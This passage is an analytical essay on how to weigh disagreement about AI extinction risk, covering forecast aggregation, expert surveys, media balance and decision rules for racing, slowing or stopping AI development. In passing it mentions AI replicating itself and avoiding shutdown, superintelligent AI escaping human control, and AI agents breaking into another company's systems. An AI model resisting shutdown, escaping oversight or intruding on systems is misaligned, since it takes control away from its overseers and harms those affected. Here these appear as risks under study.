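Forecasters' records on nearer-term questions help a little. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a spring 2026 survey of AI experts and "superforecasters" (people with unusually accurate forecasting records). Both groups predicted how long a software task the best AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. Their median answers were tasks that take a human expert 3.4 and 3.5 hours. Before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model,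 so both groups had probably underestimated the pace of progress. But someone can underestimate how fast AI will improve and still be right about whether people will keep control of it.

Elga thinks that peers are rare in messy disputes. He describes Ann and Beth, who are at opposite ends of the political spectrum and disagree about abortion. Ann also thinks Beth is wrong about whether people have souls and whether doctors may withhold treatment from some terminally ill infants. Even if Ann sets aside her own reasoning about abortion, she doesn't expect Beth to get it right, so she doesn't count Beth as a peer. Elga uses the example to show that the equal weight view doesn't require people to give up all their controversial opinions.

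Yudkowsky and LeCun are in a similar position. They disagree about extinction, about how gradually AI will improve, and about how easily people will correct its failures. Each can therefore rate the other's judgement about extinction below his own, so the equal weight view hardly requires either of them to change his estimate. Since people have to adjust least under this view when their disagreement is deepest, it gives no general reason to settle on a figure between the two estimates.

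Elga accepts that 99 peers who independently reach the same answer should outweigh one person who reaches another, but opinions about AI are often not independent. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models how likely AI was to cause extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. Their median answer was 10%, and nine-tenths of the answers were between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than among human experts. These answers should not be counted as 241 independent opinions, because the models learned from much of the same text. The same problem applies, to a lesser degree, to people who have all read the same few books and forums.

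### Averaging 1% and 90%

Someone who gives every forecaster equal weight still has to choose how to average the forecasts. If one forecaster puts the chance of extinction from AI at 1% and another puts it at 90%, the arithmetic mean is 45.5%.

A common alternative is to take the geometric mean of the odds. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so 1% becomes 1 ÷ 99, or about 0.0101, and 90% becomes 90 ÷ 10, or 9. The geometric mean is the square root of their product, √(0.0101 × 9) ≈ 0.30. Dividing these odds by one plus the odds gives a probability of 0.30 ÷ 1.30 ≈ 23%.

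Adding a second forecaster who says 1% lowers the arithmetic mean to (1 + 1 + 90) ÷ 3 ≈ 31%. The geometric mean of three numbers is the cube root of their product, so the geometric mean of the odds is ∛(0.0101 × 0.0101 × 9) ≈ 0.097, or a probability of about 9%. The median, the middle value when the forecasts are in order, is 1%. The results are very different if the added forecaster says 90% instead.

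| Forecasts | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, 90% | 45.5% | 23% | 45.5% |
| 1%, 1%, 90% | 31% | 9% | 1% |
| 1%, 90%, 90% | 60% | 48% | 90% |

The "middle" of expert opinion can therefore be anything from 1% to 90%, depending on the method and on who counts as an expert.

The geometric mean has a good record on ordinary questions. Satopää and colleagues (2014) tested several methods on forecasts that about 1,300 people had made about 69 geopolitical questions, and the geometric mean was more accurate than the arithmetic mean or the median. It also gives extreme forecasts more influence, which helps if the people making them have special knowledge. But if the sceptic in the first row had said 0.01% instead of 1%, the geometric mean would have fallen from 23% to 3%, while the arithmetic mean would barely have changed. This sensitivity is worrying because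 few people can say whether their estimate of the chance of extinction is 1% or 0.01%.

*Average probabilities, not log odds* defends the arithmetic mean. In its example, one expert gives a probability of 10%, another gives 1%, and the listener doesn't know which of them to trust. The arithmetic mean is 5.5%, and the geometric method gives about 3%. The arithmetic mean is exactly right if one expert has the correct account and it is equally likely to be either of them.

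The dispute about AI looks more like this second kind of case, because the forecasters have rival accounts of how controllable advanced AI will be. That favours 45.5% over 23%. But 45.5% is correct only if the two accounts are equally likely, and the forecasters disagree about how likely each one is.

### A middling probability can justify a drastic policy

Even if averaging gave the right probability, the right policy wouldn't have to be moderate. In any other industry, a 9% chance of killing everyone, the figure in the example, would justify drastic measures. If that is the chance of extinction by 2100 and the risk is the same every year, it comes to about 0.13% a year. That is roughly 13 times the limit the US nuclear regulator sets for damage to a reactor's core, an accident that may kill nobody.

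Many risk frameworks call a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years "intolerable", according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. The 9% in the example works out to about 0.6% over five years. But a catastrophe in these frameworks can be far smaller than human extinction, and extinction would justify a much stricter limit.

Some people inside the AI companies react to such numbers in the same way. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reports that in September 2026 Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction from AI at 10% or more and called this "ridiculously high". CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) reports that an Anthropic researcher also gave a figure above 10%, after a colleague had resigned over similar concerns.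 Numerically, 10% is a fairly moderate estimate, much closer to LeCun's than to Yudkowsky's.

Someone can believe the same 10% and still oppose a ban, for example because they expect it to fail or to cause a worse danger. Choosing a policy requires separately comparing what each option would do.

### What the surveys show

In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Their median answer was 5% and their mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean was more than three times the median because a minority gave very high figures. Either number could be reported in a headline as what the average researcher thinks.

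The choice of people matters at least as much. The audience at a public Harvard event about existential risk answered nearly the same question before the event began, and their median answer was between 40% and 60%. People who choose to attend such an event are not typical. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates by 11 well-known people, from less than 0.01% (LeCun) to 99.9% (Yampolskiy). The median is 20%, counting each range as its midpoint. A politician who wanted to sound moderate could therefore call 5%, 20% or 50% the middle estimate.

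The list also puts Karnofsky at 50%, though his estimate in 2023 was a range from 10% to 90%. A single number in the middle makes him look much surer than he was.

Two surveys reported in 2026 produced results that seem to conflict but may be compatible. Decrypt's *Transformed, Not Terminated* describes a large survey, reported in June, in which few AI researchers were worried about extinction, though many were worried about jobs. In November, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. The samples may have differed, and a lot had happened in between. But both results could also be true of the same people, since a researcher can want to slow down without thinking extinction is likely.

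The best recent forecasts come from the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys the same experts every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the 339 experts, who include people from industry and academia. Narayanan, who defends the "normal technology" view, co-wrote the paper. About half of the variation in the panel's forecasts came from disagreement between experts, which a single average would hide.

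In May and June 2026 the panel estimated the chance that AI would kill more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert said 2% if AI progressed slowly until 2030 and 10% if it progressed rapidly. In the slow scenario AI would still be only a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it could match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical tasks.

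If these were the only two possibilities and were equally likely, the overall risk would be about 6%. But the separate figures are more useful than this average, because people can move towards one of them as they learn how fast AI is progressing. Much of the evidence that AI was speeding up its own development came out after this survey closed.

### Why sceptical and worried forecasters did not converge

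The Forecasting Research Institute has also tested whether discussion would reduce disagreement among forecasters. In its 2022 tournament, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on various risks exchanged arguments over several months, with incentives to forecast accurately. Hadshar reports that the superforecasters still put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2.13%, while the specialists put it at 12%.

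Neither group clearly deserves more trust. The specialists knew more about the subject, but people who already fear AI are more likely to choose a career studying its dangers. Of the experts in the tournament, 42% had attended meetups of the effective altruism movement, which has long worried about AI, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The superforecasters had good records, but on questions that were much easier to check.

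In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were sceptical of the danger from AI and 11 who were worried about it. They read each other's arguments, talked, and looked for the questions that divided them. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that neither group moved much towards the other. Afterwards, the worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. The arithmetic mean is about 10%, and the geometric mean of the odds gives 1.7%.

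If the participants had regarded each other as peers and followed Elga's rule, they should have moved their forecasts a long way. They didn't, and *Why can’t anyone agree on how dangerous AI will be?* (2024), Best of AI's summary of a Vox article, attributes this to disagreements about the long-term future and who had the burden of proof, rather than to a lack of information. The sceptics wanted strong evidence before accepting that humanity might soon come to an end. The worried group thought building something more intelligent than people was dangerous enough that somebody should have to show it was safe. Averaging their forecasts doesn't settle which starting point is better.

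The participants also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. One of the most promising was an evaluator such as METR finding that AI could replicate on its own and avoid being shut down. But they expected the answer to one of their best questions to close the 20-point gap by only about one percentage point. They agreed much more about the next thousand years. The sceptics saw a 30% chance, and the worried group a 40% chance, that AI would severely harm humanity in that time, for example by causing extinction or a large fall in population. Much of the disagreement was therefore about how soon the danger would come.

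Some of the disagreement may also have been about definitions. The study counted an event as an existential catastrophe only if humanity died out or civilisation collapsed almost completely for at least a million years. One reader put the existential risk from AI at about four times what this definition covered, because AI could take over without the economy or the population collapsing. Averaging this reader's estimate with someone else's makes little sense unless both refer to the same event.

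Experts and superforecasters have since converged somewhat, though on a different question. Their forecasts of how much AI will have affected society by 2040, on a ten-level scale, were 0.36 apart in summer 2025 and 0.17 apart in spring 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute found that both groups had raised their forecasts, the superforecasters by about twice as much. They may have been responding to what AI had done in the meantime.

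The superforecasters are also no longer relaxed about AI in general. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, they gave a 70% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. The experts gave 62% and the public 35%. Forecasters disagreed more about whether such events would make governments act before AI could kill a tenth of humanity.

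Koçak and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in a study of podcast guests' arguments, which first appeared in December 2025. The guests rarely disagreed about present facts. Factual claims made up 39% of the premises in the arguments about existential risk, but only 19% of the root disagreements. LeCun, for instance, expects people to have AI assistants that block manipulative AI systems the way a spam filter blocks email. Yampolskiy compares permanently safe AI to a perpetual motion machine, because it would require very complex software to run without a bug for a century or more.

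Researchers can test parts of both arguments, for example by measuring how often an AI assistant fails to notice manipulation by a more capable model. They could not work out which tests to run from a probability halfway between LeCun's and Yampolskiy's. Koçak and colleagues warn that disagreements like this one could turn into conflicts of identity and values.

### False balance in the media

Journalists can also split the difference, by giving two sides equal space. Maxwell and Jules Boykoff's *Balance as Bias* (2004) examined 636 articles about global warming that four leading American newspapers published between 1988 and 2002. About 53% gave roughly equal attention to the view that people were contributing to global warming and the view that natural variation explained it. Climate scientists had by then largely agreed that people were contributing. The Boykoffs concluded that journalists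 had misinformed readers by following the norm of balance.

The main difference between AI risk and climate change is that AI researchers have not reached a consensus about extinction that balanced coverage could misrepresent. A newspaper that quotes one researcher who fears extinction and another who doesn't is reporting a real division. The climate dispute was also about the cause of a change that scientists could already measure, whereas forecasts of extinction are about AI systems that nobody has built yet. So although either side could accuse journalists of "false balance" for interviewing LeCun or Yudkowsky, the accusation would not answer the interviewee's arguments.

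Balance can still mislead people about narrower questions. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, and an article that gave half its space to someone who denied this would repeat the mistake in the climate coverage. A debate between a guest who says 1% and a guest who says 90% also leaves out the 5% that the median researcher gave in 2023. Reporters can avoid this by saying roughly how many experts hold each view, and whether they disagree about how capable AI will become, how soon, or how well people will control it.

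## Is the middle policy a safe choice under deep uncertainty?

People often defend an intermediate policy as the safe choice under deep uncertainty, when nobody can agree on the probabilities, the relevant models or the value of the outcomes. They may concede that slowing AI down isn't ideal in any particular future, but argue that it avoids the worst mistakes of both sides. This argument is attractive under deep uncertainty because it doesn't need an averaged probability of catastrophe. But it does need an assumption about what slowing down would achieve if AI turned out to be dangerous.

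### An invented example

Suppose a government can race to build advanced AI, slow down or stop. AI is either easy or hard to make safe, and the government can't tell which. It scores the outcomes from 0, where everyone dies, to 100, where people soon enjoy all the benefits of AI. Racing is worth 100 if safety is easy and 0 if it is hard. Stopping is worth 40 either way, because people survive but go without the benefits. Slowing down is worth 80 if safety is easy, because the benefits arrive late.

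If safety is hard, slowing down is worth 60 when the extra time is enough to solve the problem. Otherwise, everyone still dies, only a little later, and slowing down is worth 0.

| | Safety is easy | Safety is hard, slowing is enough | Safety is hard, slowing is not enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Slow down | 80 | 60 | 0 |
| Stop | 40 | 40 | 40 |

Suppose safety is as likely to be easy as hard. If slowing is enough when safety is hard, its average value is (80 + 60) ÷ 2 = 70, against 50 for racing and 40 for stopping, so the middle policy is clearly best. If slowing is not enough, its average value falls to 40. Racing is then better than slowing if safety is easy (100 against 80) and equal to it if safety is hard (both 0), so slowing can't be the uniquely best choice, whatever the odds. A government should then race if it is optimistic about safety being easy, and stop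 if it is pessimistic.

Slowing lies between racing and stopping in both versions, so the government can't tell from that position which version it is in. It needs an estimate of how effective partial measures are. Let q be the chance that slowing is enough when safety is hard. At even odds that safety is hard, slowing has an average value of 40 + 30q, which exceeds racing's 50 when q is above one third. Two advisers who agree on those odds should still recommend different policies if one puts q at 20% and the other at 50%.

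The threshold changes with the chance that safety is easy:

| Chance that safety is easy | Better of racing and stopping | Slowing is best if q exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Stopping | 59% |
| 20% | Stopping | 50% |
| 40% | Equal | 22% |
| 50% | Racing | 33% |
| 60% | Racing | 50% |
| 75% or more | Racing | Never |

Slowing has to achieve the least to be the best choice when racing and stopping look equally good, which gives some support to the idea that undecided people should choose the middle. But someone who thinks making AI safe is very probably hard should prefer a stop that works, unless partial measures are more likely than not to be enough.

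### Rules for choosing without probabilities

A government that can't estimate these chances at all might use a rule that doesn't require them. Decision theorists have proposed several, and they disagree about when to choose the middle policy.

Under maximin, the most cautious of the rules, the government chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. If it knows that slowing is enough, the worst outcomes are 0 for racing, 60 for slowing and 40 for stopping, so it chooses the middle policy and slows down. If it knows that slowing is not enough, or doesn't know either way, the worst outcome of slowing is 0, so it stops.

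Under minimax regret, the government compares each outcome with the best one it could have had in the same circumstances. The difference is the regret, and the government chooses the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. If slowing is enough, slowing has a largest regret of 20 (80 instead of 100), while racing and stopping each have a largest regret of 60. If slowing is not enough, slowing and racing both have a largest regret of 40, and the government might as well race, since racing never does worse than slowing. But if the government doesn't know which is true, the largest regret is 40 for slowing and 60 for each of the others, so it slows down.

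This formal rule does support the middle policy under deep uncertainty, which is when people want support for it. However, the rule doesn't use probabilities, so the government would still slow down even if the chance that slowing is enough were one in a million.

The choice under minimax regret can also change when someone adds an option that nobody takes. Suppose the government knows that slowing is not enough, and an adviser proposes a crash programme worth 0 if safety is easy and 100 if it is hard. Racing, slowing and the crash programme now each have a largest regret of 100, while stopping still has 60. The government switches from racing to stopping because of a proposal it rejects. Similarly, an unavailable apartment changed which of the others Simonson's students preferred.

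Hurwicz's rule, named after the economist Leonid Hurwicz, mixes pessimism with optimism. The government picks a weight between 0 and 1 for the worst outcome of each option and gives the rest to the best outcome. If slowing is enough and the weight on the worst outcome is *a*, racing scores 100(1 − *a*), slowing scores 80 − 20*a* and stopping scores 40. Slowing wins whenever *a* is above one quarter. If slowing may not be enough, its score drops to 80(1 − *a*), which is never better than racing. The government then races if *a* is below 0.6 and stops if it is above. A government that gives the best and worst outcomes equal weight would therefore race, not slow, in this second case.

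| Rule | Slowing is enough | Slowing is not enough | Nobody knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | Slow down | Stop | Stop |
| Minimax regret | Slow down | Race, tied with slowing | Slow down |
| Hurwicz | Slow down if *a* is above 0.25, otherwise race | Race if *a* is below 0.6, otherwise stop | Race if *a* is below 0.6, otherwise stop |
| Average value at even odds | Slow down | Race | Slow down if q is above one third |

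All four rules can lead to the middle if slowing is enough. If nobody knows whether it is, the answer depends on the rule, and there is no agreed way to choose between rules. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (2023) studies a class of problems in which even perfect data would leave the effects of a policy uncertain. One weak test of a decision rule is that no other rule does at least as well in all circumstances and better in some. In these problems every rule passes, "no matter how exotic". The paper also shows that people who follow maximin keep the status quo regardless of the data. Similarly, the government in the example would still refuse to race under maximin after decades of reassuring results, as long as it couldn't completely rule out that safety was hard.

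### When splitting really does reduce risk

The economist Charles Manski has made a careful formal case for splitting. In *Diversified Policy Choice with Partial Knowledge of Policy Effectiveness* (2009), he imagines a disease called x-pox that infects everybody and kills anyone who goes untreated. One of two treatments works, but nobody knows which, and taking both is fatal. If a health agency gives everyone the same treatment, either everyone will survive or everyone will die. If it gives each treatment to half the people, exactly half will survive. Manski thinks a reasonable person could defend either choice.

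The case for splitting gets stronger if the disease arrives in waves, because the agency can learn from the first patients which treatment works. *Adaptive partial policy innovation* (Manski 2008) finds that when the best policy is unclear, the minimax-regret choice is always to divide the population between policies, unless there are large fixed costs or moral objections to treating people differently.

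The same calculation works in the AI example if the effects of AI stop at national borders. Suppose slowing is not enough, and countries with 60% of the world's people race while the rest stop. The world gets 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 40 = 76 if safety is easy and 0.4 × 40 = 16 if it is hard. Both are 24 short of the best possible result, a smaller regret than the 40 from racing everywhere.

But the result relies on a condition Manski states elsewhere, that treatment is "individualistic", meaning that one person's outcome doesn't depend on how others are treated. A superintelligent AI that escaped human control in one country would also harm the countries that had stopped. Manski notes that a single x-pox patient can't diversify. A community can split its patients between treatments, but each patient takes only one and either lives or dies. Humanity is in the patient's position when the danger is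 extinction.

Splitting is more useful for the parts of AI policy where harm stays local. If California requires published safety frameworks and Illinois requires independent audits, other states can compare the results and copy whatever works. Funders can likewise divide their money among approaches to alignment. Nobody has to choose a moderate policy for this to work, since one state could be very strict and another very lax.

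### Why closer to the ideal can be worse

The example so far favours the middle policy because slowing never does worse than racing when safety is hard. Real partial measures can do worse. A policy halfway between two others can also have results outside the range of theirs, though people tend to assume otherwise, and Manski gives an example from education. In an experiment called the Perry Preschool Project, 67% of children who attended a preschool programme later graduated from high school, compared with 49% of those who didn't. A government might offer the programme without requiring it. If parents mostly enrolled the children it helped and kept the others at home, the graduation rate could be higher than 67%, and if they did the reverse it could be lower than 49%. Without assumptions about the parents and the programme, Manski could conclude only that the rate would be between 16% and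 100%.

Economists have a general result about this, the theory of the second best, which Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster published in 1956. An ideal economy meets several conditions. If an economy can't meet one of them, meeting the others is, in general, no longer desirable. For example, a monopoly that pollutes a river produces too little of its product and too much pollution per unit. If the government can't control the pollution, breaking up the monopoly may make people worse off, because the new competitors will produce more of both.

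The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz gives a simple numerical case in *On Lipsey and Lancaster and Wiens on the theory of second best*. The ideal value of some quantity is 7, but only values below 6 are achievable. The best achievable value may be 2, in which case getting as close to 7 as possible would be a mistake.

Several arguments about AI have this structure, in which moving towards the ideal on one measure may make the world more dangerous. The ideal might be for every developer to stop large training runs, chip production and work on better algorithms at the same time. If governments can stop only the training runs, progress may be dangerously fast when the ban ends, as Karnofsky feared in 2023. If only the most careful company stops, the careless ones take the lead.

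But the theorem doesn't show that partial measures usually backfire. Schwarz points out that it concerns quantities that trade off against each other and whose value depends on the others. He finds it plausible that the achievable state closest to the ideal is still the best one if people list only what they value for its own sake and more of each is always better. In *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think*, David Wiens extends the theorem well beyond economics but also argues that its implications are more specific than people think. Lipsey (2012) says in *A Critique of Ng's Third-Best Theory* that the effect of any one policy change depends on the context. So neither "it's a step in the right direction" nor "half-measures always fail" is enough to settle whether a training cap would help. Its supporters have to say what will happen to chips, algorithms and foreign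 competitors in the meantime.

### Precaution and its price

If the middle policy isn't automatically safe, a government might prefer maximin, which means choosing the policy with the least bad worst case. According to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, scholars of regulation commonly hold that maximin can justify precautionary rules when a new technology creates a nontrivial risk of catastrophe and nobody can quantify the costs and benefits. Lawfare presents AI as a prime example.

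In *Paralyzing Principle*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects to precaution as a universal rule because there are risks on all sides. Someone who refuses every option that might cause serious harm has no options left, because doing nothing might cause serious harm too. Building advanced AI might kill everyone, but not building it might leave people to die of diseases that it could have cured.

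Sunstein is more sympathetic to a narrower principle for catastrophic harm, which he discusses in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*. Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, exists when people can list the possible outcomes but can't assign probabilities to them. Sunstein starts from three conditions under which the philosopher John Rawls thought maximin made sense: the probabilities are unknown, the chooser cares little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and the other options could end in something unacceptable. In an example he borrows from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner, one option either gets you $100 or gets you shot, and the other gets you either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If you have no idea of the odds, it is easy to give up a possible extra $50 to avoid the risk of being shot.

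AI arguably meets the conditions about unknown probabilities and unacceptable outcomes, but it doesn't meet the one about gains, because few people would be indifferent to cures for major diseases. Sunstein thinks that condition is too strict anyway, since taking precautions nearly always means giving something up. He would ask how much worse the worst case is than the alternatives, and how much people would lose by avoiding it. A government can often answer these questions roughly without probabilities. He thinks strong protective measures are reasonable when a genuine catastrophe is possible and waiting to learn more would be imprudent.

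He also argues against applying maximin everywhere. A society that paid a high price to eliminate each of a thousand possible catastrophes of unknown probability would soon have nothing left to spend on less severe but still terrible dangers that are 90% likely. This is a weak objection to spending on AI in particular, unless many other threats are as plausible and as severe. But it does mean that the fact that a threat could kill everyone isn't enough on its own to justify a policy.

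Excessive caution could do great harm. *Guys I might be an e/acc*, a forum post whose title refers to "effective accelerationists", roughly estimates how much. The writer had mostly agreed with a book calling for a global ban, then wondered how strongly to support a pause. The estimate assumes 60 million deaths a year, a ten-year pause and a 10% chance of doom without one. If advanced AI would have ended death as soon as it arrived, the pause could allow up to 600 million deaths, equal to about 7.5% of everyone alive today. Counting only people now alive, the pause would be worth it only if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 7.5 percentage points, three quarters of the whole risk.

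But the assumption that AI would end death is extremely generous to opponents of a pause. If AI prevented one death in ten, a pause would have to lower the risk by only 0.75 percentage points to be justified, and counting future generations would reduce that figure much further. The calculation is still useful because it shows what someone would have to believe to oppose a pause on these grounds. Sætra and Danaher (2023), in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, warn that people who exaggerate a risk may devote more resources to reducing it than it justifies, and lose benefits as well.

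A ban might also do harm that this sum leaves out, if governments enforced it through intrusive surveillance or never lifted it. If that harm reduced the value of stopping from 40 to 10, racing would be better than stopping whenever the chance that safety is easy was above 10%, instead of 40%. People who agree about AI may therefore still disagree about a ban, because they have different views of what life under it would be like.

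### Keeping options open

Another reason for caution is that people can end a pause but can't undo extinction. If people will learn something before they have to choose, an option that leaves later choices open has extra value, which economists call option value.

Suppose the government in the example can pause before deciding, but loses 10 points by doing so. If it learns during the pause whether safety is easy or hard, it will race and get 90 or stop and get 30, an average of 60 at even odds. That is more than the 50 from racing immediately. If it learns nothing, it will have to gamble anyway, with an average of 40. So pausing is better than racing immediately if the government has more than an even chance of learning the answer.

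The value of a pause therefore depends heavily on what researchers would do with the time. Some opponents argue that safety researchers achieved little before 2020, when GPT-3 first gave them a general-purpose system to experiment on. That is a fair objection to a pause in 2015, but a much weaker one in 2026, because researchers could keep studying the very capable models that already exist.

A pause also keeps options open only if people can end it safely. In the comments on *AI pause will likely backfire*, one critic agreed that progress could be more abrupt if governments paused development temporarily and then removed all the limits at once. Governments could instead lift the limits gradually. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who did much to draw attention to AI risk, worried in a 2023 interview that people might become so frightened that they never built advanced AI. He thought this unlikely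 but said it would be a tragedy.

Robust decision making is a method developed at RAND for planning under this kind of uncertainty. Analysts test each policy against many possible futures without first agreeing on which is most likely. They find the combinations of assumptions under which the policy fails, change it to protect against them, and test it again. The table of thresholds for q is a very small version of this. It shows that slowing fails when safety is hard and partial measures are weak, so an analyst would look for something to add for that case, such as an agreement to stop if certain warning signs appear.

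A plan that adapts to new evidence needs someone who can recognise the evidence and has to act on it. Responsible scaling policies were meant to adapt in this way, but Anthropic's test results were ambiguous when the company needed them to be clear, and it could withdraw its promise to stop.

### Whether a middle path exists

Some people think that no partial measure will be enough. Mowshowitz wrote in 2023, in response to Bostrom's interview, that there might be "in practice, no middle path". The only choices might be to build human-level AI almost as fast as possible and hope that safety is easy, to build it in the belief that being replaced by AI is good, or never to build it. He thought a middle path would require restrictions that stopped only the dangerous systems, lasted indefinitely and didn't turn people against AI in general, and he couldn't picture how the world would achieve them.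 He has since supported several intermediate measures, including the July 2026 letter on pacing.

Yudkowsky and Soares are more definite. In *Resources for Chapter 13*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they call a long global ban on advanced AI development "the only real path forward". They reject a wait-and-see approach because nobody knows where the critical thresholds are. They also want to ban research, because they think more breakthroughs might make it effectively impossible to stop people from building superintelligence. They think the world can't rely on its usual trial and error in this case, because the early errors would kill everyone.

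*Why not use international cooperation to build AI safely* also rejects a cautious international project. It argues that a team of alchemists can't turn lead into gold any better than one can, however carefully they agree on a plan. If nobody has a method for making superintelligence safe, cooperation doesn't supply one. In 2023, Yudkowsky had already argued in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* for a ceiling on the computing power anyone may use in training, which governments would lower over the years as training methods improved.

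In terms of the example, Yudkowsky and Soares think that safety is hard and that q is close to zero. If they are right, slowing is a mistake and stopping is clearly best. They don't need to be very confident that partial measures would fail. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that safety is easy should prefer a reliable stop to slowing, even with a 50% chance that slowing is enough. A good reply would not just call this position extreme, but show that safety is easier than they think, that partial measures achieve more, or that the stop they want isn't available.

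One reply is that slowing down provides information. Suppose slowing is never enough by itself, but people may notice the danger in time to stop, and so get 40 instead of 0. If the chance of this is *w*, slowing averages 40 + 20*w* at even odds, which beats racing when *w* is above one half. Yudkowsky and Soares would say that *w* is low. They write in their supplement that warnings may come, but that people must prepare now to use them. That seems right, and it supports some intermediate measures, since preparing includes tracking chips, training inspectors and agreeing in advance on what to do.

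Another reply is that partial measures build the institutions a stronger policy would need. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* argues that a temporary monopoly on developing human-level AI would give the developer breathing space, and that short pauses of a few months might do a great deal of good. A few months could save everyone if researchers have promising methods but not enough time to test them, but will make hardly any difference if they are the alchemists of the analogy.

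Governments can also tighten a partial measure. In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, the blogger felipecalerof argues that a pause doesn't maximise the time people have at the most critical levels of capability. He proposes adjustable, layered restrictions on the computing power used for AI research, plus a deployment tax based on what a model can do. But if algorithms keep improving, dangerous training will need fewer chips, and restrictions on them will work less well each year. This supports the supplement's case for acting soon. It also means that a partial measure that leaves governments better able to stop later is worth much more than one that reduces the risk slightly today but lets that ability disappear.

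Some advocates of a halt accept part of this. In *Can a technology really be stopped?*, Yudkowsky and Soares say that building kill switches into chips and planning how to shut down data centres clearly wouldn't solve the problem, but would be fairly cheap and could help in marginal cases. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that countries reach a treaty in stages. So The Decoder goes slightly too far when it reports that Yudkowsky's position leaves no middle ground and that he considers everything short of prohibition meaningless. He did tell the New York Times that anything other than an effective shutdown treaty would be "a sad little consolation prize", but he can think a partial step is far from enough and still prefer it to nothing.

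The reply about feasibility matters most in practice. One commenter on *AI pause will likely backfire* thought a pause was very unlikely to get enough international backing, so governments would either go ahead with too small a coalition or give up. For someone who puts the chance that safety is easy at 10%, a guaranteed stop is worth 40. If the campaign for a stop has an even chance of success, and failure means the race continues, the campaign is worth (40 + 10) ÷ 2 = 25. A guaranteed slowdown is then better than the campaign if q is above 31%, whereas q must be above 59% for it to be better than a guaranteed stop. But if a failed campaign would still produce a slowdown, they lose little by asking for the stop first.

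### When a compromise is worth accepting

The last argument for the middle policy is that people who would otherwise block each other can agree on it. This is a good reason to compromise, but it too depends on whether the policy works.

Suppose a sceptic puts the chance that safety is easy at 90%, a worried person puts it at 10%, and both put q at 50%.

| | Race | Slow down | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
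| Value to the sceptic | 90 | 75 | 40 |
| Value to the worried person | 10 | 35 | 40 |

Both much prefer slowing to the other's favourite, so it is a very good compromise. But if they agree that q is zero, slowing is worth 72 to the sceptic and 8 to the worried person, and both would rather race. They might still sign an agreement to slow down because it looked fair, even though both would be worse off than if they raced.

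Even when slowing works, the sceptic needs a reason to agree to it. If the race continues while the two argue, the sceptic gets 90 by refusing. The worried person has to offer something in return, such as relief from conflicting state laws, or persuade the sceptic that a deadlock will lead a frightened government to ban AI altogether.

A trade like this needn't be a midpoint. Sætra and Danaher suggest that people worried about extinction and people worried about present harms could form a strategic alliance to pass regulation covering both sets of risks while there is a political opportunity. Each side would get most of what it cares about without having to change its estimate of the other's risk. Sætra and Danaher expect some critics to refuse because those critics believe the people warning of extinction have a sinister agenda.

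In *On Compromise and Rotten Compromises*, the philosopher Avishai Margalit (2009) tells a story about Levi Eshkol, an Israeli prime minister famous for compromising. Asked whether he wanted tea or coffee, Eshkol supposedly answered, "Half and half." Margalit's point is that a taste for compromise can blind people to the need to choose. A slowdown would be this kind of compromise if it were long enough to lose the benefits of AI but too short to make AI safe.

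Margalit thinks political compromises are mostly good, and very good when people make them for peace. Some are shabby, which is bad, but people need not always avoid them. He would forbid only "rotten" compromises, which establish or maintain an inhuman regime, one that combines cruelty with humiliation. His examples are the American Constitution's acceptance of slavery and the Munich agreement of 1938, which he considers rotten mainly because Hitler was the other party.

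By this definition, a weak AI law is at worst a shabby compromise. A deal that helped a dictatorship use AI to control its people permanently would be much closer to a rotten one. Margalit's categories fit extinction less well, because a company that gambles with everyone's lives isn't setting up a regime of cruelty and humiliation. Someone who finds the gamble intolerable, like the reader who refused to bargain over limbs, needs a different principle, perhaps that nobody may impose a serious risk of death on people who haven't agreed to it. That principle can't require zero risk, because that would forbid air travel, so people would still have to argue about how much risk is too much.

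Margalit does give some support to people who accept a weak agreement because a stronger one seems impossible. He holds a society responsible only relative to its "live options", meaning options on its members' horizon, especially those that a significant number of members choose. He blames Jefferson for accepting slavery because abolition was a live option at the time. A global halt to AI may not have been a live option in 2023. That is harder to say of compulsory testing or a slowdown in 2026, when most Americans wanted AI to slow down and several of the people building it had asked for the means to slow it.
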